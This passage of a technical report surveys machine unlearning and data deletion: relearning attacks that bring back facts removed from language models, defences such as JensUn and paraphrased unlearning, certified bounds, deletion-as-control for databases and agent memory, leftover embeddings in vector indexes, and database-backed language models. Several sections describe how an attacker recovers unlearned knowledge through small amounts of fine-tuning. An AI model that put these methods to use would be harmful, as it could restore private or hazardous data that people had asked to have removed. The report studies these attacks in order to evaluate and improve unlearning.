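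The vulnerable methods included random relabelling, which trains the model on wrong labels, and SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from its original ones. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger network and two other image datasets. Recovery was somewhat weaker when they replaced the retain set with new images of the same kind, which suggests that familiar training examples are especially effective at restoring what the model learned alongside them.

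Results from image generators are more mixed. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned generators with a retrained one after an attack with 20 examples and 50 updates. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, every unlearned generator produced more of the forgotten class than the retrained one, while on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, every unlearned generator produced less. The MNIST result also departs from the exact standard, even though it looks like success, because a generator that resists learning a class behaves differently from one that never saw it.

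For facts that a large language model learned in pre-training, this control would require repeating the entire pre-training. Deeb and Roger's closest substitute is the model that had never seen the random birthdays.

### Why a little training is enough

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that a text's sentence structure matters more than its topic in bringing back forgotten content. An earlier benchmark, which ranked relearning data by closeness of topic, had linked closer topics to more recovery, but the closer sets were also larger and so received more training steps. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

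In the main experiment, a model had to forget the full names of ten invented authors from TOFU. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded the same way as the forgotten questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the questions about the same authors recovered none of the forgotten names, even when it ran for a long time, while training on the questions with the same wording recovered them within a few updates.

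The answers all began with nearly the same phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Yoon, Hong and colleagues measured the model's loss on the phrase and on the name separately, and found that unlearning had suppressed the phrase more than the name. Relearning restored the phrase, and the model could then produce the name again. This may also explain part of the earlier result from Hu and colleagues, because their relearning questions could have shared both wording and authors with the missing titles.

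Xiao, Xu and colleagues found a related pattern in the model's activations. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most from text to text. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many texts share them. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. In a simplified linear model of training, they derive that the share reversed along direction k is approximately

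1 − exp(−c σₖ² T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a positive constant. If c σₖ² T is 3 for a dominant direction, an attacker reverses about 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack reverses only about 3%.

Siddiqui and colleagues also measured how far each method moved the weights from the original model, and the methods that moved them least were generally the easiest to reverse. For SCRUB, the straight line from the unlearned weights to the original ones crossed no region of poor accuracy, whereas the line between the original and retrained models did.

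### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Each of these explanations suggests a defence. Yoon, Hong and colleagues paraphrased the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, so that the model could not lower its score by suppressing one phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, the attack did not bring back the forgotten names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because it needed fewer steps to forget.

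Siddiqui and colleagues tried moving the weights further from their original values. One method adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set, and another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but they had the lowest accuracy on test images.

The minor-component method from Xiao, Xu and colleagues removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning acts mainly on the remaining directions. The method helps only modestly by itself. On the dataset of years, RMU reduced accuracy from 68.4% to 33.0%, and the attack raised it back to 64.3%. With the minor-component method added, accuracy after the attack was still 54.9%. The best results came from combining a different unlearning loss with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions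 from the gradients. Accuracy after the attack was then 39.4% without the minor-component method and 30.9% with it, and the lower figure is close to guessing on four-option questions.

JensUn, the method that Singh and colleagues propose, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions it should forget. It measures the gap between the model's output and this answer with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit, so the loss cannot grow indefinitely as it does in gradient ascent. Early updates are also smaller than with the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence, so they do less damage to the rest of the model. If the model initially gives a token of "No idea" a probability of 0.001, the size of the gradient is about 0.007, compared with about 2 for Kullback–Leibler.

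Singh and colleagues tested JensUn on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars. They phrased each question in many ways and counted the fact as remembered if the model answered any version correctly. The original model remembered 76% of the facts. The table gives the results after unlearning and after two kinds of further training. Answer quality is the share of comparisons in which the unlearned model's answer to a general request beat the original model's, so 0.5 means the two are equally good.

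| Method | Unlearning steps | Answer quality | Remembered after unlearning | After training on unrelated data | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 400 | 0.15 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU | 400 | 0.36 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 200 | 0.48 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn | 400 | 0.53 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The number of unlearning steps strongly affects how well unlearning resists relearning. After 200 steps of JensUn, the model appeared to have forgotten all the facts, but training it on the retain set brought back 23% of them. In a stronger test, Singh and colleagues trained the unlearned model on the forgotten questions from two of the five topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 5% of those questions correctly after 200 steps of relearning and 15% after 1,000.

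These are large improvements on the methods that failed in 2024, but how much an attacker recovers depends partly on how hard they try. Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates and training lengths against RepNoise, an earlier defence designed to resist fine-tuning, and recovered as much as they did when they fine-tuned the original model. The experiments on JensUn and the minor-component method also used facts from pre-training, so there was no retrained model to compare with. Even if JensUn resists relearning very well, it can still behave very differently from a retrained model, which would not reply "No idea" to every question about the forgotten facts.

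Resistance to relearning can also be a sign that unlearning has broken the model. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a random or destructive update also moves the weights far, so judging robustness by that distance could give a collapsed model a good rating.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) presents TRIAGE, a set of tests that can help detect this kind of damage. TRIAGE measures how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight, before and after unlearning, on three kinds of text: the forgotten material, related material that the model should keep, and general text. If the sensitivity on general text changes nearly as much as on the other two, TRIAGE classes the update as "globally destructive". Across 12 unlearning methods and four language models, Ataee and Triantafillou found that updates with similar forgetting scores could change a model's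 internals in very different ways.

Damage can also be more local. With RMU on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the sensitivity changed by about 7% on the forgotten material, 6% on related material and only 0.2% on general text. Yet perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose roughly a hundredfold on the related material that the model was supposed to keep, an increase that a test on general text alone would not have detected.

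The models unlearned with JensUn and with the combined minor-component method do not seem to have collapsed. JensUn models gave answers about as good as the original model's, and models unlearned with the combined method scored between 63.8% and 64.7% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.1% before unlearning.

### What a certified bound promises against relearning

The (ε, δ) bound in certified approximate unlearning still holds after further training. Suppose an attacker takes a model retrained without a certain user's data and trains it further on some fixed dataset, and the resulting model outputs the user's street with probability 0.02. If the unlearning method is certified with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the same attack on the unlearned model succeeds with probability at most 1.105 × 0.02, or about 0.022.

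This follows from the definition. Once the attacker fixes the data and random seed, further training is a function that turns starting weights into final weights. Some set S of starting weights leads to a model that names the street. The certificate limits the probability of every set of models, including S, and averaging over random seeds leaves the limit unchanged. The limit therefore holds for any training method and any amount of computation.

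Siddiqui and colleagues found a gap that a meaningful certificate would rule out. If a certified model almost always reached nearly 100% accuracy after relearning and a retrained one almost never exceeded 60%, a certificate with small ε and δ would be false. Either the proof would contain an error or the operator would have violated one of the proof's assumptions.

However, the bound limits only the difference from a retrained model. If the street also appears in a retained document, or in the attacker's own training data, both the unlearned model and the retrained one may learn to name it. A large ε also allows a large difference. With ε = 3, the probability in the example could rise from 0.02 to about 0.40. The bound applies only under certain conditions, such as a convex loss or a maximum number of removals.

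Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU have no bound that an attack could violate, so the successful attacks on them do not refute certified methods. Siddiqui and colleagues' noise-based defence resembles certified methods that fine-tune with noise, but it uses a fixed amount of noise with no bound derived from it.

Some unlearning proofs cover a model's scores but not its weights. In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) introduce SALA, which adjusts an unlearning method so that the model's score on each example resembles the score that retraining would give. They prove a limit on the difference between the two distributions of scores, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Under simplifying assumptions, including exact knowledge of the scores that retraining would produce, the limit is about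 0.10. In their experiments, the measured difference was about 0.11. This limit gives no guarantee against relearning, because further training acts on the weights, and two models with the same scores can have different weights.

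## A deletion standard that covers both databases and models

The guarantees described so far compare one trained model with another. A memory store has no training algorithm to rerun, and it can do things a classifier can't, such as show one person's message to another. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2023) defines a standard, called deletion-as-control, that applies to both memory stores and models. After a person asks for deletion, the operator's stored data and future behaviour may depend on that person's data only through the effects it has already had on other people. Whether a database meets this standard depends on what its delete command does and how the software arranges the remaining data.

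### Logical state and stored state

The logical state of a store is its contents as users see them, such as the set of numbers {10, 17}. The stored state is the arrangement of bytes, including gaps, markers and leftover copies. Many stored states can represent the same logical state.

Let σ be a sequence of operations, each labelled with the user who made it, and let σ₋ₓ be the same sequence without any of user x's operations. A store supports logical deletion if, for every σ and every x,

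σ followed by delete(x) leads to the same logical state as σ₋ₓ.

In other words, ending with delete(x) is equivalent to x never having acted.

History independence concerns the stored state. Two sequences of operations are logically equivalent if they lead to the same logical state. A store is weakly history independent if equivalent sequences that start from an empty store always produce the same distribution of stored states. It is strongly history independent if this holds from every starting state. Both definitions compare distributions because some data structures use random numbers.

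*Practical Foundations of History Independence* (2015) explains that the stored state may reveal any history that the logical state reveals, but nothing more. A message board that displays posts in order of arrival can therefore store that order. A set of numbers has no order, so its stored form must not reveal which number arrived first.

### A hash table with seven slots

A hash table computes each item's position from the item itself, so software can find the item without searching the whole table. Suppose a table has slots 0 to 6, and each number goes in the slot that matches its remainder after division by 7. If that slot is occupied, the number goes in the next free one.

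Both 10 and 17 have remainder 3 when divided by 7. If a user inserts 10 and then 17, 10 goes in slot 3 and 17 in slot 4. If the user then deletes 10, the software leaves a marker called a tombstone in slot 3 so that later searches continue past it. If the software emptied the slot, a search for 17 would start there, find nothing and stop.

| Operations | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|
| insert 10, insert 17, delete 10 | tombstone | 17 |
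| insert 17 | 17 | empty |

The logical state is {17} in both rows, so the delete command worked. But the stored states differ, so the table is not history independent. Anyone who reads the bytes can tell that the table once held another number with remainder 3. If the numbers range from 1 to 100, there are only 13 candidates. Even without the tombstone, the position of 17 would show that something else was in slot 3 when 17 was added.

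A sorted list avoids this problem. Inserting 10 and 17 gives [10, 17], and deleting 10 leaves [17], exactly as if the user had inserted only 17. The software must also overwrite the space it no longer uses. Each update to a sorted list can take time proportional to the list's length, but Cohen and colleagues cite a hash table by Blelloch and Golovin that is strongly history independent and takes constant time on average.

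### How deletion-as-control works

Deletion-as-control compares a real run of the system with a hypothetical one. In the real run, the operator interacts with Alice and everyone else until it has processed Alice's deletion request. In the hypothetical run, Alice is absent, but the operator receives the same messages from everyone else.

Let R be the random bits that the operator used in the real run. An operator satisfies (ε, δ)-deletion-as-control if there is a way to choose random bits R′ for the hypothetical run such that

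- R′ and R have distributions within (ε, δ) of each other, in the same sense as for certified unlearning, and
- the two runs end in the same stored state with probability at least 1 − δ.

The operator's stored state then has an explanation that does not involve Alice and is about as plausible as the real one. The definition compares stored states, not just the answers users receive, because an operator that secretly kept Alice's data could publish it later.

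Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly history-independent store with logical deletion satisfies (0, 0)-deletion-as-control. In their proof, the real run ends with Alice's deletion, so it reaches the same logical state as the run without her. An earlier theorem by Hartline and colleagues implies that such a store has exactly one stored form for each logical state once the random bits are fixed. If both runs use the same random bits, they therefore end with the same bytes.

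An approximate version of the theorem covers stores that are history independent only up to (ε, δ). It requires the bound to hold even when users choose their operations after seeing the store's earlier outputs. To show why, the paper describes a store that begins by publishing a random string and keeps a full log only if the first item inserted is that string. A user who chose every operation in advance would almost never trigger the log, but a user who reads the string can trigger it by inserting the string first. The attack on SISA by Gupta and colleagues also relied on requests that depend on earlier outputs.

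### Why Bob's copy may stay

Suppose Alice posts a message on a public board, Bob copies it into his own post, and Alice then deletes her account. The hypothetical run still includes Bob's post, because it uses the messages that other people actually sent, even though Bob has nothing to copy in that run. So the board must remove Alice's post but may keep Bob's.

Cohen and colleagues regard this as unavoidable if people may use one another's data freely before deletion. Otherwise the operator would have to work out what Bob would have written if Alice had never joined. The rule also partly settles which counterfactual to use for the home address, since it keeps other people's messages as they were.

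Whether the exception for Bob also covers an agent depends on who counts as the operator. If the operator is only the memory store, the agent is an outsider like Bob, and its summary of Alice's note could stay. If the operator is the company that runs both, the summary is part of the company's own stored state and has to match the hypothetical run. The broader reading fits the paper better, since the paper's "data controller" is whoever collects and processes the data. It also prevents a company from keeping Alice's data by having its own software copy it.

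### Machine unlearning as a special case

Cohen and colleagues treat a trainable model as another data type. Its logical state is the current set of training examples, and its operations add an example, remove one or produce a trained model. The stored state includes the weights, the dataset and anything else the operator keeps to make later updates faster.

History independence then requires that, after a deletion, all of this stored state has the same distribution as if the operator had started with only the remaining examples. For the weights, this is the definition of exact unlearning. Allowing a difference of (ε, δ) gives certified approximate unlearning. A tombstone in a hash table and a forgotten book title that returns after relearning are the same kind of failure, because the stored state reveals more than the current data do.

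The paper finds that published definitions of unlearning are weaker than full history independence. Some compare only the published model, not everything the operator keeps. Some allow deletions but not insertions, and nearly all assume that people choose their requests in advance. The methods are often better than these definitions require. For example, Cao and Yang's subtraction method is deterministic and satisfies the strong version if the operator also stores the dataset in a history-independent form.

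### Append-only logs and soft deletes

Cohen and colleagues do not analyse agent memory, so the conclusions about it here are this report's own application of their theorem. The theorem applies to a design only if its store supports logical deletion and is strongly history independent.

An append-only log never overwrites a record, so the software deletes one by adding an entry that marks it as deleted. If the logical state is what the agent can currently retrieve, logical deletion works, but the old record is still in the stored bytes, so the log is not history independent. Some systems also let users query the agent's memory as it stood last month, which makes the full history part of the logical state. The log may then be history independent, but it fails logical deletion, because a log with an insertion and a deletion differs from an empty log. The theorem does not apply in either case.

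SurrealDB, a database company, sells an agent memory with several kinds of deletion. When a user corrects a fact, the system closes the old belief "in time" and keeps its history, according to SurrealDB's *Supersession, decay, and forget*. The default forget command is a soft delete that hides matching records from the agent but leaves them in storage for audits, according to SurrealDB's *Forgetting memories*. A separate purge option erases the records and their history, although a log may still show who ran the command and when.

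That log entry would not exist if the user had never stored anything, so even a purge falls short of the (0, 0) standard. The company may have good reason to keep the entry, since it helps show that the company carried out the request. Strict history independence therefore conflicts with the audits that Thudi and colleagues consider essential. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a record of the deletion that omits the deleted content, and to state that the guarantee does not cover that record.

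### Vector indexes

Many agents search their memories by comparing embeddings, usually with an index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a graph that links each embedding to some of its near neighbours. A search follows these links towards the query. *Dynamic Graph Indexing for Label-Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) notes that HNSW systems commonly mark a deleted entry and skip it in results but leave it in the graph.

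In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored embeddings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles in ChromaDB, a popular vector database, and deleted 500 of them. The database no longer returned the deleted records, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file. In a test on 98 biographies of living people, a program that reconstructs text from embeddings recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places from deleted entries.

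Deleted entries can also affect searches for other records, because searches still pass through them. In a smaller test, 95% of result sets differed between an index with soft-deleted entries and one without them. That figure probably overstates the usual effect, because the test queries were very close to the deleted entries. Some of the difference may also have come from building a new index, which was necessary because the software has no delete function for this type of index.

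Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting deleted embeddings and destroying the key. This reduced recovery of personal details to zero in their tests, but the encrypted entry can stay in the graph with its links. They also suggest repairing the graph by joining the deleted entry's neighbours to each other.

Even a repaired graph may differ from one that never included the entry, because the deleted entry was still there when later entries were linked. Insertion order measurably affects the index. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), inserting one dataset in random order instead of file order raised search accuracy by about two percentage points on average. At equal accuracy, the index built in file order needed about 1.4 times as many distance calculations.

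A safer method is to discard the graph and build a new one from the remaining embeddings, inserted in a fresh random order. If nothing from the old graph affects the new one, the result has the same distribution as an index that never included the deleted entry. HNSW's speed guarantees also depend on random insertion order. This method requires a full rebuild for every deletion or batch of deletions, much like retraining a model from scratch.

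### Merged notes

Merging breaks logical deletion itself, for example when a merge command replaces two notes in a store, a and b, with one combined note and doesn't keep the originals.

| Operations before delete(a) | Store before delete(a) | What delete(a) should leave |
|---|---|---|
| insert(a, "12 Mill Lane"), insert(b, "after six"), merge | "12 Mill Lane, after six" | "after six" |
| insert(a, "after six"), insert(b, "12 Mill Lane"), merge | "12 Mill Lane, after six" | "12 Mill Lane" |

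Before the deletion, the store is in the same state in both rows. Any rule for delete(a) must therefore give the same result in both, and that result is wrong in at least one of them. Overwriting old bytes or rebuilding the index would not help, because the store no longer has the information it needs to delete correctly. Cohen and colleagues make a similar argument about a store that retains only its most recent user. They conclude that an operator may have to keep enough records of all its users to be able to delete one of them.

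One solution is to keep the original notes with their labels and treat the combined note as derived from them. To delete *a*, the software removes the original and writes a new combined note from *b* alone. It must not start from the old combined note, because that was written using *a*.

Rebuilding one summary is not always enough. Suppose the store merges notes whenever it has three separate ones. It merges notes a, b and c, and then d arrives and stays separate. Without a, the store would have merged b, c and d. If the user deletes a and the software rebuilds the summary from b and c, the logical state is wrong because d is still separate. To correct it, the operator has to replay everything that happened after a arrived.

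SurrealDB records which rows each derived row came from, and its forget commands follow these records to remove summaries and merged facts as well. The commands follow at most four steps of derivation, so a row five steps away could remain.

Proving that the store and the model each satisfy deletion-as-control does not prove that the whole agent does. Cohen and colleagues prove that two systems running side by side satisfy it jointly if each does so separately and one of them meets the (0, 0) standard with answers that do not depend on random choices. But their proof assumes that the systems run independently, and in an agent, search results go into the model and the model's output goes back into the store.

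### Deletion-as-confidentiality

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, by Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, sets a stricter standard, which Cohen and colleagues call deletion-as-confidentiality. In its hypothetical run, Alice never contacts the operator, and everyone else may behave differently as a result. Both the operator's final state and everything other people have seen must have nearly the same distribution in the real and hypothetical runs.

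A private file storage service can meet this standard, but a public message board can't. Once Bob has read Alice's post, he has seen something he would not have seen without her, and deleting the post can't change that. Garg and colleagues accept this consequence because an operator that has shared someone's data can no longer ensure that every copy is deleted. They also offer a weaker version of the standard for operators that share data but pass deletion requests on to the recipients.

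An assistant that gives a courier the user's home address would fail the strict standard even if it later deleted the address from its memory. Under deletion-as-control, the courier may keep the address, but the assistant must delete its own copy. Deletion-as-control seems to suit agents better, since much of their usefulness comes from dealing with other people.

A store that meets the strict confidentiality standard usually also meets deletion-as-control, but not always. Cohen and colleagues describe a store that ignores Alice's deletion request if another user has submitted her secret channel number. It passes the confidentiality test, which assumes that Alice sends messages only to the operator and so can't tell anyone else the number. It fails deletion-as-control because that standard allows her to tell Bob, who could then submit it.

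A proposal by Godin and Lamontagne goes too far in the opposite direction by letting an operator keep anything that other people have already seen. For example, a message board might never have to delete a post that someone had read.

### When an operator may do nothing

Under deletion-as-control, an operator can sometimes ignore a deletion request. In the simplest example from Cohen and colleagues, the stored state is a string of random bits, and each message from a user flips some of them. Suppose the string starts as 1011 and Alice flips the second and third bits, which gives 1101. An operator that started with 1101 and never heard from Alice would have the same string, and that starting point was equally likely. If the operator has not kept the original string, it doesn't need to change anything when Alice asks for deletion.

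Differential privacy extends this idea to useful results. Suppose an operator collects data, computes an (ε, δ)-differentially private result, such as a noisy statistic or a model trained with noise, and deletes the raw data. The operator then satisfies (ε, δ)-deletion-as-control even if it ignores all deletion requests.

For example, suppose a service has 1,000 users and adds random noise of typical size 10 to its user count before publishing it, which gives ε = 0.1. The published count is 1,004. Without Alice, the true count would be 999, and the probability of publishing 1,004 would differ by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. The service can therefore keep the published count when she leaves.

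If all 1,000 users ask for deletion, the service can still display 1,004, because the guarantee covers each person separately. History independence would require a number near zero. For a group of 30 people, the factor rises to e^3, or about 20, so the group as a whole has little protection.

Thudi and colleagues object to definitions of unlearning that let model owners claim success when they "do not need to do anything". Cohen and colleagues reply that if one person had almost no influence on a result, there is almost nothing to remove. They add that the General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous information, although it is unsettled whether differentially private results count as anonymous.

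The two papers disagree less than this exchange suggests. Thudi and colleagues mainly criticise definitions that look only at the final weights. They accept certified methods, such as differential privacy, if someone verifies that the operator used the certified algorithm. Differential privacy requires adding noise during the original computation, so an operator that trained a model in the ordinary way can't use this argument after a deletion request arrives.

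Doing nothing is harder to defend when the operator should never have had the data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with the photo app Everalbum. Cohen and colleagues cite the settlement as the FTC's first use of "algorithmic disgorgement", which is meant to deprive a company of the benefits of improperly obtained data. They write that differential privacy should not protect a company from such an order. The same reasoning could apply when many people withdraw consent together, because a model can benefit greatly from a group's data even if no single member's data matters much.

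Differential privacy also works poorly for an agent's notes about one person, because a useful note must depend heavily on that person. When Chakraborttii and colleagues added differentially private noise to embeddings, searches found 55.8% of the correct top ten results at ε = 100 and only 0.4% at ε = 10. The method works better for statistics about many users. In another example from Cohen and colleagues, a public telephone directory deletes a person's listing from a history-independent store but leaves a differentially private count of its users unchanged. A company that runs agents could similarly delete notes about a person from a history-independent store and leave differentially private usage statistics unchanged.

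### Deletions that expose other people's data

A deletion can satisfy deletion-as-control and still reveal information about people whose data remains. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the median as an example. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and their company publishes the median, 40. The person who earns 60 asks for deletion, so the company publishes a new median, 30, which is the lower of the two remaining middle values. This reveals that somebody earns 30, which the original median did not. Recomputing the median without the deleted salary is exactly what retraining from scratch would require, and perfect retraining satisfies deletion-as-control.

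The paper also proves that, for some tasks, retraining perfectly after each deletion can expose almost the entire dataset, even when a single differentially private answer reveals little about it. Someone who controls a small number of records can delete them one at a time and use the updated answers to reconstruct the data. The paper therefore proposes that updated results should reveal nothing about the remaining data beyond what the original result and the deleted values already reveal. Exact sums and public message boards can meet this requirement, but a shared agent memory that returns only the closest note to each query might not, because once that note is deleted, the same query returns someone else's.

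## A language model that keeps its facts in a database

Deleting a fact from a database achieves little if the model that reads the database also has the fact in its weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) designed a language model, the LMLM, that looks facts up in a database instead of memorising them. The published version (2026) changed "Large" in the title to "Limited". To make an LMLM forget a fact, an operator deletes the matching rows without changing the weights.

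### How an LMLM learns to look facts up

Each fact in the database has the form (entity, relation) → value. To build the database, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the facts in a small set of documents, trained a smaller model to do the same, and ran that model over about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced 54.6 million facts. The smaller model also inserted a lookup into the training text before each fact, so a sentence about Napoleon became:

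Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The LMLM trains on this text by predicting each next token, as usual, but with some tokens left out of the loss:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens),

where mₜ is 0 for the value inside the brackets and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for every other token. The model therefore learns to write the query "Napoleon, Birth Date" and to copy the result, but it gets no direct training in filling in the result itself.

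When the trained model writes a query, software converts the query to an embedding and finds the most similar entry in the database. If the similarity is at least 0.6, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the software inserts that entry's value into the text. Otherwise it inserts the word "unknown". Approximate matching is useful because the model might write "Date of Birth" where the database has "Birth Date". But after somebody deletes the right entry, the search can find a different one.

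Lookups make small models much more accurate. In a test that checks the facts in generated biographies, Zhao and colleagues found that 31.9% of the statements from an LMLM with 382 million parameters were correct. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0%, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0%.

### Deleting invented authors

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, the benchmark of questions about invented authors. They deleted the database rows for 10 of the authors. The forget set was the 200 questions about them, or 5% of the data.

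TOFU measures forget quality and model utility. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a model trained only on the retain set. A low p-value means the two models behave differently on the forgotten questions, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as a pass. Model utility is an average score on questions about the other invented authors, real authors and general facts.

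After the deletion, with no further training, the LMLM's forget quality was above 0.05 and its utility had not fallen. Negative preference optimization (NPO), the strongest gradient-based method in the comparison, lost some utility. Other gradient-based methods either failed to forget or lost much more utility.

The comparison has some limits. Zhao and colleagues note that the probability-based scores are not directly comparable between the LMLM and the other methods, because the LMLM's reference answers include lookups. They also assumed that the database contained everything in TOFU. The model they tested began as an ordinary Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They taught it to use lookups with one pass over some annotated Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned it on TOFU. The result therefore concerns facts from fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found easier to remove than facts from pre-training.

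A p-value above 0.05 is also much weaker evidence than a proof of exactness. Suppose the retrained model answers 20 of the 200 forgotten questions correctly and the unlearned model answers 32. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the unlearned model would pass despite getting 12 more answers right. With fewer questions, even larger differences in accuracy would pass. TOFU's test compares whole distributions of scores, but it too can miss a real difference when the sample is small. It also compares only the models' outputs, not their weights.

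### What the weights may still contain

Deletion is exact for the list of rows, because removing a row leaves the same rows as if nobody had ever added it. This is called logical deletion. It does not change the model's weights, which were trained on text that included the fact.

Masking a looked-up value doesn't fully stop it from affecting the model's weights. In the sentence about Napoleon, the date appears again just after the lookup, and this second occurrence counts towards the loss. Its effect is usually small because the model can copy the date from the lookup. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that token's score is 0.01, compared with 0.999 if it had to rely on memory and gave the token a probability of 0.001. The gradient is larger early in training, before the model has learned to copy. The masked value is also still part of the input, so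 it affects how the model learns to predict the text that follows.

The queries that the model learns to write can also reveal information. If a web page mentions someone's prison sentence, an LMLM trained on it may learn to look up "Prison Sentence" after that person's name. Deleting the row removes the length of the sentence, but the model might still write the query, which suggests that the person was sentenced to prison. The model also trains in the ordinary way on any fact that the annotator missed, so it may store that fact in its weights.

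An LMLM therefore fails the formal test that Deeb and Roger proposed, which requires that the final weights contain no information about the deleted answer. If Napoleon had been born on another day, the weights would be slightly different. The evidence is mixed on whether anyone could recover the date from them in practice.

Zhao and colleagues found evidence for the design when training on TOFU. With ordinary training, a model soon learned to predict the values that the design masks, but with masking its loss on them stayed high. However, the 382-million-parameter LMLM still completed 38.5% of factual statements correctly with its database turned off, compared with 58.1% with the database and 52.0% for the ordinary model. Some of its correct answers without the database are probably guesses, since a sentence that begins "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" has only a few likely endings,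 but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

### An audit of 12,228 deletions

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether deleted facts come back through the weights or through the database. They asked the 382-million-parameter LMLM the same questions under three conditions:

- with the full database
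- with the fact deleted and retrieval on
- with the fact deleted and retrieval off.

A correct answer with retrieval off must come from the weights or a lucky guess. If the model answers correctly only with retrieval on, the answer came through the database, even though the fact has been deleted from it.

The audit covered 2,038 facts, each with six styles of prompt, for a total of 12,228 cases. For each fact, Raeesi and Roed deleted the main row and every row that stated the same fact under other names. They used the database that Zhao and colleagues released and twelve small ones of their own about countries, politicians and sports. For each subject, they built four versions:

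- Base has one row per fact.
- Alias states the facts under alternative names.
- Collision adds similar rows with different values.
- Noise adds differently worded rows that lead to the same value.

The model gave the deleted answer in 14 of the 12,228 cases (0.11%) when retrieval was off. With retrieval on, the results depended heavily on the database.

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, retrieval on |
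|---|---|---|
| Released LMLM database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | about 33% | 13.6% |

In one example from the Noise version, the deletion procedure removes the row United States → Capital → Washington, D.C., but leaves the row Government of United States → Seat of Government → Washington, D.C. The second row has a different subject and relation, so the procedure does not treat it as the same fact. But its embedding is close to that of the query "United States, Capital", so the search returns it and the model still answers "Washington, D.C." In the Collision version, the closest remaining row is United States → Largest City → New York City, so after the deletion the model gives the false answer "New York City" instead of the correct one.

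The results behind these averages vary widely by subject. In the Noise database about politicians, the model answered almost nothing correctly even before deletion, so there were almost no answers that could come back. Without that database, the Noise figure would be about 21%. In the Noise database about countries, 45.6% of the deleted answers came back when the model was asked direct questions. Its average score on those questions fell by only about a quarter, from 0.63 to 0.47.

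These figures are probably higher because Raeesi and Roed had their software return the closest entry even when no entry was similar enough. Zhao and colleagues' software returns "unknown" in that case. The difference may explain why some answers came back even in the Base databases, which have no alternative rows for the same fact. For instance, the closest entry might be about another country with the same value. An operator could reduce such errors by keeping Zhao and colleagues' similarity threshold, although a close paraphrase could still pass it.

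The 0.11% figure may underestimate what the weights contain. With retrieval off, the lookup returned "unknown", and a model that has learned to copy lookup results may repeat "unknown" even if its weights contain the answer. This could explain part of the gap between 0.11% and the 38.5% of statements that the same model completed without its database, though the two tests also used different facts and scoring rules. A relearning attack on the weights would be a stronger test.

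### Would the answer have come back anyway?

Reconstructing a deleted fact from the remaining rows does not necessarily violate the exact standard, even though it looks like a failure to forget. Suppose somebody had built the database about countries without the row for the capital but with the row for the seat of government. The same query would have found the same row, and the model would have given the same answer. A deletion procedure that prevented this would make the system less like one built without the deleted row.

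*Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (2026) describes a similar standard for ordinary databases, called P2E2. If someone deletes an employee's salary band, for example, others may still be able to work it out from the remaining columns. P2E2 requires the deletion to undo only what storing the salary band added, so anything people could infer before it was stored may stay inferable.

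This defence works only if the remaining row does not come from the deleted data. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* requires that deleted data have no influence on anything else the operator stores, unless the user deletes that too, so an operator must track how it uses each person's data. If the annotator extracted both rows about Washington from one sentence and the sentence's author withdraws it, both rows must be deleted. The second row could stay if it had come from an unrelated page. Raeesi and Roed wrote the extra rows themselves to stress-test the system, so the 13.6% measures how much neighbouring rows can restore, not how often an operator has left behind data it should have deleted.

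Deleting a row can also remove too much. If three articles give the same birth date and one writer withdraws their article, exact unlearning would keep the row, because a database built from the other two would still include the date.

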